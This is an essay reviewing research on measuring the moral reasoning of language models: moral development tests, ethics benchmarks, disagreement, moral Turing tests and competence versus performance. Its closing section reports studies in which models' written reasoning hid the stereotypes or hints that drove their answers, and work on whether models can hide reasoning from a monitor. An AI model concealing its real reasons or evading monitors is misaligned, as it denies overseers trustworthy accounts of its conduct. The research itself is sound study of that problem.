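Trained raters give the record one overall grade on a four-point scale from "poor" to "strong", rather than adding up points for the four parts. An overall grade makes sense when one failure can spoil the whole consultation, as when a consultant analyses a question well but has misunderstood what the patient wants. But two raters may give the same grade for different reasons. This method also relies more on individual judgement than counting justifications does, so evidence that raters agree is especially important. Pearlman's team described their testing as preliminary and recommended more before wider use.

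The tool grades the written record, so a consultant who calmed a frightened family could get a low grade for writing about it carelessly. The developers could answer that the record matters in its own right, because the next doctor on the ward will rely on it. The tool is well designed for assessing records, but a hospital that wants to know how its consultants treat people would also have to watch them at work or ask the families.

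### Giving the tests to language models

Tanmay and colleagues gave the Defining Issues Test to seven language models in 2023. They used five of Rest's stories and wrote four new ones, which could not have been in the models' training data. One of the new stories concerns Rajesh, a teacher who can rent a house in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood only if he eats meat there in secret. Because a statement's position may affect whether a model chooses it, the researchers changed the order of the statements and options to make 48 versions of the prompt for each story.

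GPT-4 scored 55.68, within the range for graduate students. GPT-3, an older model, scored 29.84, close to the random average of 30.56, and often ranked the first, third, fifth and seventh statements highest regardless of their content. Results varied a good deal between stories. No model did better than chance on two of the nine, and GPT-4 did worse than most of the other models on Rajesh's story. Without one story, about an escaped prisoner, GPT-4's average would have been 58.81. The authors caution against taking the scores at face value, though they also ask whether models might one day replace judges and juries. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of research in this area, puts the GPT-4 result under the heading "Surface Competence and Its Limits".

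Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave four chatbots the revised, five-story version of the test in August 2025. Each chatbot took the test ten times. The table shows the average percentage of points for considerations of personal interest (Stages 2 and 3), maintaining norms (Stage 4) and principle. The last column gives the N2 score, which combines a preference for principled statements with rejection of personal-interest ones.

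| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P-score | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.84 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.71 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.94 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.25 |

All four chatbots scored about as high as graduate students did on the original test. ChatGPT 5 had the highest P-score and Claude 4 the highest N2 score, but the differences between the two are not statistically significant. Claude 4.1 scored clearly lower than Claude 4 on both measures. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments in training may be responsible, but they compared only finished products, so they could not test this.

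The small variation between ten runs of Claude 4 shows that it gives similar answers when researchers repeat the same prompts, but not that it would do so if they changed the wording. Nor can researchers treat ten runs of one chatbot like answers from ten people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested whether answers to three questionnaires stayed consistent under alternative wordings, reversed answer options and different sentence endings. In one set of results for a questionnaire on moral values, consistency ranged from 0.41 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.85 for Centaur. Translation errors could also affect scores in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), which gave models the Defining Issues Test in several languages and used Google Translate to turn the answers into English.

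Models have done less well on Lind's test. *Evaluating the Moral Competence of ChatGPT in Medical Ethics* reports a test of ChatGPT on both the doctor's story and the workers' story. When other researchers gave the test to people and chatbots, the people consistently scored higher. This is compatible with the models' high P-scores, because picking out principled statements is different from rating arguments by their stage when they support a conclusion the model rejects. A low C-score might mean that a model favours arguments for its own verdict, as people do, or that its ratings vary haphazardly. The C-score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the pattern of the model's 24 ratings could help.

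Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, returned to Kohlberg's original idea of classifying the reasons respondents produce. They collected over 600 written answers to six dilemmas, including Heinz's, from 13 language models and had another language model assign each answer to a stage. Of these answers, 55% were at Stage 5 and 31% at Stage 6, whereas they put about half of people's answers at Stage 4. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference.

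The authors call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that when companies train models to give answers people approve of, the models acquire the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. They acknowledge that the answers alone can't prove this. Their comparison with people is also weak. They cite the 2018 Moral Machine experiment as a source for the human figures, but it recorded which road users people thought a self-driving car should spare and did not assign anyone to a stage. The model that did the scoring also probably applied a looser standard than a trained human scorer would, since it placed 31% of the models' answers at Stage 6, which Kohlberg's team had removed from their manual.

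The paper also didn't check its classifications against human ones. Three models judged the answers and gave average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about individual answers, and developers had trained all three to value the same kind of language. The dispute over Emler's experiment has a parallel here, because a respondent who knows which considerations sound principled can score well whatever reasoning produced the answer.

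Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed close to the same stage across all six dilemmas, and they take this rigidity as a sign that the models weren't responding to the problems. But Kohlberg expected a person's reasoning to stay at one stage across dilemmas, and saw that consistency as evidence of a real structure. The same result can't count in favour of people and against models without a further reason, such as that a model's answers don't reflect facts that differ between the dilemmas. The stage scores don't show whether this is the case.

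Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the authors considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. On Kohlberg's theory, most choices don't belong to a particular stage, as the nurse's case illustrates, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a serious inconsistency. But Kohlberg did think that people at the highest stages tend to agree on some verdicts, such as that Heinz should steal the drug.

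Kasat and colleagues propose testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the correct action. A model that only imitates moral language should then choose the wrong action. This would handle the problem of lofty wording better than any stage score does, but someone would first have to establish which action is correct.

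## Can an ethics test for AI be scored when people disagree about the right answer?

The test that Kasat and colleagues propose needs an answer key. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can write one, and they conclude that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is.

### The argument from ground truth

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

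1. A benchmark is a dataset combined with a metric, and researchers use it to measure how well a model performs a particular task.
2. The metric compares the model's outputs with a ground truth, meaning the answers that are in fact correct. For a set of animal photographs, the ground truth is which animal each one shows.
3. A benchmark of how ethical a system is therefore needs moral facts, and researchers need some way of knowing them.
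4. Even experts dispute whether moral facts exist, so AI researchers aren't entitled to assume that they do.
5. If there are no moral facts, the benchmark measures something else, such as agreement with people's preferences or conventions.
6. If there are moral facts, current methods still fail, because AI systems face an endless variety of situations and no dataset can include them all.

The final step in LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is the variety of situations, which they call the long-tail problem. They need this step to conclude that an ethics benchmark is impossible even if the assumption researchers rely on is true. Without it, the argument would show only that researchers haven't defended that assumption.

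### How an opinion survey became an answer key

The main example is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that are about to crash. Players choose between two outcomes, such as killing several pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the passenger. The scenarios vary the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. By 2018 the game had collected nearly 40 million decisions. Players around the world tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

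These findings are about what people say they prefer, and Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, has said that the project was meant to be descriptive. But Awad and two of his co-authors also helped propose a "voting-based system for ethical decision making", which would automate such choices by aggregating people's opinions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

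The substitution of majority preference for the right answer is easy to miss because each step looks harmless. Researchers find which outcome most players prefer in each crash and record it as the right answer. They then score a car's software by how often it chooses that outcome. Suppose one company's software matches the majority in 950 of 1,000 crashes, a competitor's matches it in 900, and the first company advertises its software as more ethical. The scores measure only how well the software conforms to majority opinion. If most players had spared people of higher social status, the software would have earned points for doing the same.

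LaCroix also thinks that such tests misuse moral dilemmas. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the person, and philosophers use the two cases to ask what explains the difference. LaCroix says that dilemmas have no right answer "by design", which goes too far, since a utilitarian thinks that both cases have one. But people don't agree on what it is, so the cases are a poor basis for scoring a test.

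### Where a realist and an anti-realist would resist

A moral realist can reply that people know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and that a test can mark a system down for denying them. Philosophers also disagree about whether numbers exist, yet teachers still mark arithmetic. LaCroix and Luccioni could answer that mathematicians share a method of proof and ethicists don't. The lack of a shared method is a good reason to distrust an answer key for the footbridge case, but a weak reason to doubt that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

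The realist can also resist the long-tail argument, because every test samples from a larger set of situations, just as a driving examiner doesn't see the candidate on every road. The long tail limits how much anyone can conclude from a pass. Suppose a system does something terrible in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations will miss the fault with a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Passing that test wouldn't be enough to certify a system as safe, but the test can still distinguish this system from one that goes wrong in one situation out of ten.

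An anti-realist could reply instead that if there are no moral facts, public opinion may be the closest thing to a standard, which would make the Moral Machine the right tool. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because many researchers present facts about opinion as if they were facts about ethics. LaCroix's objection then becomes a complaint about labelling, which a company could meet by advertising its software as "closest to majority opinion".

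LaCroix and Luccioni also consider the objection that an ethics test may not need moral facts, since software can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree about what a unicorn looks like, whereas data about morality would only record preferences or conventions. The reply is fair for contested questions, but it implies that where people agree, their agreement can provide a kind of ground truth. It also leaves out constructivists, who can hold that a fair procedure would give a question a correct answer even if every survey so far has produced a wrong one.

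A high score for matching survey answers therefore isn't a measure of rightness unless someone defends a link between matching the survey and being right. Some moral questions may still have usable answers.

One approach is to test only the questions that people agree on. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2021 with the ETHICS dataset, which contains over 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They aimed for clear-cut cases and used human annotators' judgements as the answer key, so they could report a model's accuracy as a percentage. But a model's score on clear-cut cases reveals little about how it would handle hard ones. The nurse's case would probably not qualify for such a test, since a fifth of the Turkish nursing students couldn't decide about a similar one.

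For questions like the nurse's, researchers have proposed several substitutes for a single answer key. To compare them, suppose researchers ask a chatbot 100 times whether she should report the error, and it answers "report now" 90 times and "stay silent" 10 times.

### Matching the spread of human judgements

One approach is to ask a model to reproduce people's disagreement. If 60% of people find an act acceptable, the model should accept it in about 60% of its answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind, built from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and others judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took posts from the second half of 2024 and had a language model reword them, to make the tested models less likely to rely on memory. They kept only the posts that the rewording model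 no longer recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, and then calculated the gap

Δ = |*P*(acceptable, people) − *P*(acceptable, model)|.

If 16 of 32 people accept an act and the model accepts it all 32 times, the gap between their acceptance rates is 0.5. The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a panel that pooled several models' answers. Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. Even the best models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

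Small samples explain part of this gap. If people and a model both had a 0.5 probability of accepting an act, and each group of answers numbered 32, the shares accepting it would still differ by about 0.1 on average. The measured gaps are around three times as large, so chance can't account for most of them. The tested models, such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

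The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The gap measures how well a model represents the people who answered, which matters if its job is to show users a range of views, as Russo and colleagues intend. But the gap doesn't measure how good the model's moral judgments are. A model that perfectly reproduced the verdicts of a prejudiced forum would have a gap of zero. A thoughtful forum user who gave the same verdict every time would have a gap of 0.5 on an evenly split dilemma, which is worse than the GPT models did.

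Relying on public opinion also requires moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that someone must still decide whose opinions count, how to collect them and how to combine them. Russo and colleagues, for instance, dropped replies that blamed everyone, blamed nobody or asked for more information. A similar exclusion in the Turkish student data, dropping the undecided, would raise the share for reporting from 74.2% to 92.75% and shrink the gap between the students and the chatbot from about 0.16 to about 0.03.

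### Following a stated theory correctly

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting what people think from applying moral principles. They describe the first task as predicting *P*(*j* | *q*, π), the probability of each judgement *j* about a moral question *q* in a population π. In the nurse's case, *q* is whether she should report the error, *j* could be "report now", and π could be Turkish nursing students.

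The second task uses a moral theory *T* instead of a population. The model must produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the theory's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might predict the students' answers correctly without being able to justify any of them, or reason validly from a theory that most of the students reject.

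Suppose *T* is a simple utilitarianism that judges actions by expected well-being. Reporting would reduce the colleague's well-being by 5 units. A later error would reduce a patient's well-being by 1,000 units, and reporting would lower the chance of that error from 2% to 1%. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, which is more than 5, so under *T* she should report. If the chatbot says "report, because honesty is a duty", it reaches the right verdict but fails the test, because *T* contains no such duty. At most 90 of its 100 answers can pass. If reporting lowered the risk only to 1.8%, the expected benefit would be 2 units, and under *T* she should stay silent.

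Kierans and colleagues claim that researchers often use a test of the first task as evidence about the second. Many tests rely on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of the concerns behind people's moral judgements, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. A model that scores high on care treats harm as important, but the score doesn't determine what the model should do about harm. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

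Kierans and colleagues' main example is the LLM Ethics Benchmark, which Junfeng Jiao and colleagues published in 2025. The benchmark's definition of moral reasoning includes applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but its scores depend on patterns of moral foundations. Kierans and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, and their criticism of that benchmark is convincing. Their wider claim rests on a short review of nine representative tests, including the Moral Machine and ETHICS, and not all of them have the same problem.

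A valid derivation still doesn't show that the verdict is right, because the theory may be false. It can also be unclear what a theory implies. Kant asked whether a person could will everyone to act on her principle. In the nurse's case, the answer may depend on whether her principle is "don't report harmless errors" or "hide dangers from patients". Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that no shared dataset records which norms each theory supports and how they apply, and they want experts to help build one. Until that dataset exists, a model could do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another.

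If a test scores answers against a moral theory, whoever selects and writes down the theory sets the standard. Researchers can avoid declaring one theory correct by reporting a separate score for each of several theories. If they want a single total, they have to decide how much each theory counts.

### Staying within a reasonable range

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar proposes accepting more than one answer. He follows the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens of a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. Lazar considers an answer reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for focusing on whether models match human judgements.

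Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors point out in a 2026 Nature article that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, yet companies offer the same AI systems worldwide. They suggest that a global initiative may be necessary to develop culturally specific tests, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed one of the co-authors.

Accepting any answer in a reasonable range suits the nurse's case better than requiring a single answer, but a wide range makes verdicts less informative. Suppose the nurse can report now, talk to the colleague first, report without naming her, or stay silent. If the first three options are reasonable, a program that picks at random passes 75% of the time. The chatbot scores 90% on this standard, and 100% if silence is reasonable too. Most of the useful information then has to come from the quality of the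 chatbot's reasons, so Lazar's second condition is essential.

Lazar's first condition has a serious weakness. In a society that accepted slavery, an abolitionist's answer might have fallen outside the socially acceptable range, however well she argued for it. Lazar could reply that a system advising millions of people shouldn't act as a moral pioneer. That is a sensible view of a public adviser's role, but it means the test measures suitability for that role as well as the quality of moral reasoning.

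People from two cultures may also hold the same values but give different answers because they are thinking of different consequences. For example, a nurse in a hospital that punishes mistakes may have a stronger case for silence than a nurse in one that doesn't. Researchers could check for this by asking both groups about the same imaginary hospital. If the groups still disagree, somebody has to decide whether to use one range for both or a separate range for each.

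Scoring against a range of acceptable answers also means judging each answer separately, which can miss contradictions between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing the article by Haas and colleagues, notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If reporting and staying silent are both reasonable, the chatbot passes all 100 times, even though it sometimes reverses its recommendation.

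### Agreeing with experts

Researchers could instead ask specialists in ethics and score a model by how closely it agrees with them. Specialists are more likely than forum users to know the arguments and notice a bad one. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared language models' moral analyses with those of people, including specialists.

But experts disagree too. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about 63% favoured diverting the trolley and 13% opposed it. In the footbridge case, about 56% opposed pushing the person and 22% favoured it. The rest were undecided or gave other answers.

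Disagreement among experts can make a model look better than the experts. Suppose seven of ten ethicists say that the nurse should report and three say that she may stay silent. A chatbot that always says "report" agrees with 70% of them. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, and each of the three agrees with two of the other nine, so on average an ethicist agrees with only (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/90 = 53% of the others. The chatbot therefore beats the average ethicist just by repeating the majority view. Even the chatbot that says "stay silent" in 10 of its 100 answers would be expected to agree with the ethicists 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the time.

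Researchers could avoid this by using only cases that all the experts agree on, but they would then exclude the hard cases again. They could also ask the experts which considerations matter instead of which verdict is right. However, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that scoring guides written by experts miss some reasonable analyses.

Expert agreement also can't show that the experts are right, because similar training may have given them the same blind spot. Whoever recruits the panel influences what counts as a good answer. Academic philosophers might give more weight to the patient's right to know, while senior nurses might point out that on a small ward everyone will guess who filed an anonymous report. A hospital that wants to score the chatbot this way first has to decide whose expertise the question calls for.

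## Do acceptable answers show that an AI system reasons morally?

Suppose the hospital settles on an answer key, and two chatbots both get full marks for advising the nurse to report her colleague's error. The first chatbot's advice depends on the risk that another patient will get a wrong dose, while the second's depends on the fact that texts about nurses and errors usually end with a report.

Moral performance is producing morally acceptable answers or actions, while moral competence is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. Psychologists often explain a person's performance by her competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that explaining a language model's performance this way is problematic, because a good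 answer doesn't show that the model has the understanding or concern that would normally produce such an answer in a person.

Definitions of moral competence differ. Kilov and colleagues define it as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". By that definition, the second chatbot might be morally competent if its habits happened to fit the principles. Others reserve the term for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which would exclude current models whatever they answered. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan complain in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that benchmark developers rarely specify whether they are testing moral judgement, moral assessment or moral choice.

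A hospital that cares only about the advice can reasonably rely on a chatbot's test score if the chatbot will face the same kinds of case as the test contained, since the score is then direct evidence of how it will do. But suppose the colleague has already reported the error herself. The first chatbot would stop recommending a report, and the second might not. The hospital knows a chatbot's score but not how it reaches its answers, just as someone might know a guesser's record but not the guesser's method.

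### Three problems and the tests for them

In a Nature article, Haas and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose a roadmap for testing competence. They argue that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", according to UAB Reporter, which gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant. The roadmap identifies three problems.

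Haas and colleagues call the first the facsimile problem: a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. Models have learned from much of the internet, including standard moral test questions and commentary on them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process that produces an answer resembles the reasoning it states. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the risk that a model imitates the surface features of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

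The proposed remedy is to write new questions that are hard to answer by comparing them to old ones. The article's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest even though no relatives had sex. A model that answers one strange case well may have seen a similar one, but imitation becomes a less plausible explanation if it answers many well. Test designers would also have to keep replacing the questions, because published ones can end up in training data.

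The roadmap also recommends repeating each question in different wordings and formats. The article mentions research in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. If the chatbot's advice to the nurse switches from reporting to staying silent when only the format changes, the format is influencing the verdict.

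The second problem is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations interact in a moral judgement. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap therefore proposes questions with details that can be changed, some morally relevant and others not. The invented results below show how such questions could distinguish two chatbots that do equally well on the original question. Each chatbot answers each version 100 times.

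| Version of the nurse's case | Should the advice change? | Chatbot A: "report now" | Chatbot B: "report now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on a Monday | | 90 | 90 |
| Same error on a Tuesday | No | 89 | 62 |
| Colleague has already reported it | Yes | 4 | 88 |

Chatbot B responds to the day of the week and hardly at all to the fact that makes a second report unnecessary. A test needs to change both relevant and irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. A chatbot that listed the same features for every case would get a perfect score on that check. Test designers must also decide which details are relevant, and some of those decisions are controversial. If the colleague is the nurse's sister, some people would think the nurse has a stronger reason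 to talk to her first, and others would call the relationship a source of bias.

The third problem is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures, which is why the roadmap recommends culturally specific tests. One model can also answer from several incompatible standpoints, so it may not have a standpoint of its own to test. A chatbot that gives a utilitarian answer in one conversation and a Kantian answer in another could be showing a useful skill, if the users asked for those standpoints, or it could be unstable. A tester could distinguish the two by naming a standpoint in some prompts but not others and checking whether the chatbot changes its approach only when asked.

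Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the article, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. The roadmap supports a more cautious conclusion, because if nobody has adequate tests, nobody has shown that models lack competence either.

### What 69 papers tested

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluated the ethical competence of language models from 2020 to 2025. They searched academic databases between March and July 2025, with help from AI search tools. They kept only papers that tested models and proposed or applied a method for evaluating morality, then followed citations forwards and backwards until six rounds had turned up nothing new. The final set had 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024. The team classified each paper by the cases it used, the behaviour it required of the models, and how it scored that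 behaviour.

The cases in the surveyed papers were mostly artificial. Dilemmas such as the trolley problem appeared in 37 papers (54%) and staged everyday situations in 24 (35%), while only 14 (20%) used cases from real life. Almost all the papers gave the model a case whose morally relevant features someone had already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues call this moral packaging and compare it to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". They found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information, in the form of text-based adventure games.

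The nurse's case is packaged too. It includes the facts that the dose was wrong, the patient was unharmed and the colleague has told nobody. On a real ward, the nurse might have a medication record with 200 entries, one of which lists 10 milligrams instead of the prescribed 1. A chatbot could give excellent advice about the packaged case and never notice that entry. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to notice such details moral sensitivity. A third of the papers tested, some only indirectly, whether models could weigh relevant features, and three tested whether models could tell that they needed more information.

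All but one of the 69 papers scored verdicts. Thirty-three (48%) asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 (39%) graded the quality of the reasoning. Some of the 42 papers (61%) that did not grade reasoning measured other things, such as consistency, so fewer than 61% scored verdicts alone. A larger share of the papers from 2023 onwards than of earlier ones collected and graded reasons, but none of the 69 tested whether the verdicts depended on the stated reasons.

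The survey also focuses on only half of what its authors mean by ethical competence, which includes both understanding moral reasons and acting on them. They cite evidence that a model's moral understanding doesn't predict its behaviour. A chatbot that can explain why nurses should report errors might still conceal its own mistake when managing a hospital's records.

### The moral Turing test

Seven of the 69 papers used a moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed restricting the conversation to morality, partly to avoid needing agreement on an ethical theory first. A machine would pass if judges couldn't tell it from a person.

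Allen and his colleagues saw that a machine could fail this test by being noticeably better than people, so they also described a comparative version. In it, the judge decides which of the two respondents is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, which companies have long since replaced. The researchers collected explanations of why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Five acts were moral violations, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human explanations came from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course, and raters chose the best one for each act. The researchers used GPT-4's first answer for each act, limited to 600 characters.

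The 286 American adults in the final sample compared the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of the explanations. In each pair, they chose one explanation for each of ten qualities or stated no preference. On average, they chose GPT-4's explanation as more intelligent in about three more pairs than they chose the student's. The difference was about two pairs for agreement, one for virtue and zero for compassion. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test.

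The participants then learned that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, and tried to identify it. Four fifths of them were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test with the same ten texts. That test measures how closely a text resembles what people write, so a model could improve its result by writing worse. The other test measures how good a text seems to readers.

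### Seeming good and being good

Other studies have compared models with professionals instead of students. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with ChatGPT's reply and the columnist's. The participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with an expert ethicist. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), participants rated the model's moral reasoning slightly higher than the ethicist's for morality, trustworthiness and correctness.

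These ratings measure perceived quality, and several findings suggest how that can differ from actual quality. GPT-4's explanations in the 2024 study were on average a quarter longer than the students' (405 characters to 324). When Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how the texts differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Both texts about the robbery condemn it, so a participant who preferred one was responding to its explanation or its style, and the ratings don't show which. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". To try to control for style, the researchers first gave GPT-4 a sample reply by Appiah.

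Perceived quality can also change while the text stays the same. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites research suggesting that people may discount moral decisions they believe an AI system made. If readers rate a page lower after learning who wrote it, the quality of its reasoning is still the same.

People can find moral advice convincing even when it is bad. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports the effect named in its title. If an adviser tells one user that an act is right and another that the same act is wrong, at least one answer is mistaken, unless the right answer depends on who asks. Both users may still be convinced. Some participants in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) described an AI reasoning model as more knowledgeable about morality than they were. One had considered an act "categorically wrong" until reading the model's response that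 the situation was ambiguous. That person's report can't show whether the model improved their judgement or only weakened it.

Defenders of these tests can plausibly argue that perceived quality bears some relation to actual quality in easy cases, where readers already know the answer and would presumably mark down an explanation that praised the robber. The argument is weaker for hard cases, where people most want expert advice and are least able to check it. Perceived quality is still the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know which adviser the public will trust. To learn which adviser reasons better, researchers have to grade the reasoning, perhaps step by step, by a standard other than readers' impressions.

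### Reasons that come after the verdict

Even excellent reasons that someone gives for a verdict may not explain why they reached it. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgements through quick intuitions and look for reasons afterwards. He compared moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth.

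Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people immediately say this was wrong and mention the danger of birth defects. When an interviewer reminds them of the contraception, they look for another reason, and some eventually say they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. If the danger of birth defects had produced the judgement, the reminder should have weakened it.

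In another experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word. Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained the word. Some condemned a student who had only chosen discussion topics that would interest people, and made up suspicions about him to explain their judgement.

Critics have answered in several ways. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found in 2015 that many participants didn't believe the story's assurance that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. Those participants had a reason for their judgement, but the interviewer had refused to accept it. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of Julie and Mark. People who read the strong argument and had time to think judged the act less harshly, so reasoning can change a verdict. A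 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust had only a very small average effect on moral judgement, which might disappear after correcting for unpublished studies.

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in 2003 that an intuition can result from earlier reasoning. An experienced nurse may see at once that she should report an error, because she thought hard about similar cases years ago. She gives her reasons after reaching her verdict, but they may still correctly explain it.

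Haidt's critics have shown that post-hoc justification is less pervasive than his examples suggest, but not that it is rare. Even a person's stated reasons are therefore uncertain evidence of how they reached a verdict, and it would be unfair to hold this uncertainty against language models alone. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that reasons are still valuable if they express considerations that the reasoner would also treat as binding in similar cases. A researcher can check this by varying the case. If the nurse says she would report because of the risk to future patients, she should be less inclined to report when that risk is absent.

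### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many current models write intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns against assuming they are faithful, since a chain of thought is itself generated text.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a known influence and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence against one of them. They then switched which person the evidence pointed to. The models sometimes relied on the evidence when it fitted a stereotype and dismissed it when it didn't, but their explanations never gave the stereotype as a reason.

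Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A researcher could apply the same method to the nurse's case by adding that the ward manager would prefer silence. If the chatbot then switched to silence but cited only trust between colleagues, its stated reasons would be incomplete at best.

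Despite these results, written reasoning can still be useful evidence of how a model reached its answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this depends on whether the model needs to write out the steps to get the answer. When they made tasks hard enough to require it, models found it difficult to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the steps. This finding is less reassuring for ethics tests, because a model can usually give a verdict such as "she should report" without writing anything first. Any reasons it writes could easily have played no part in producing the verdict.

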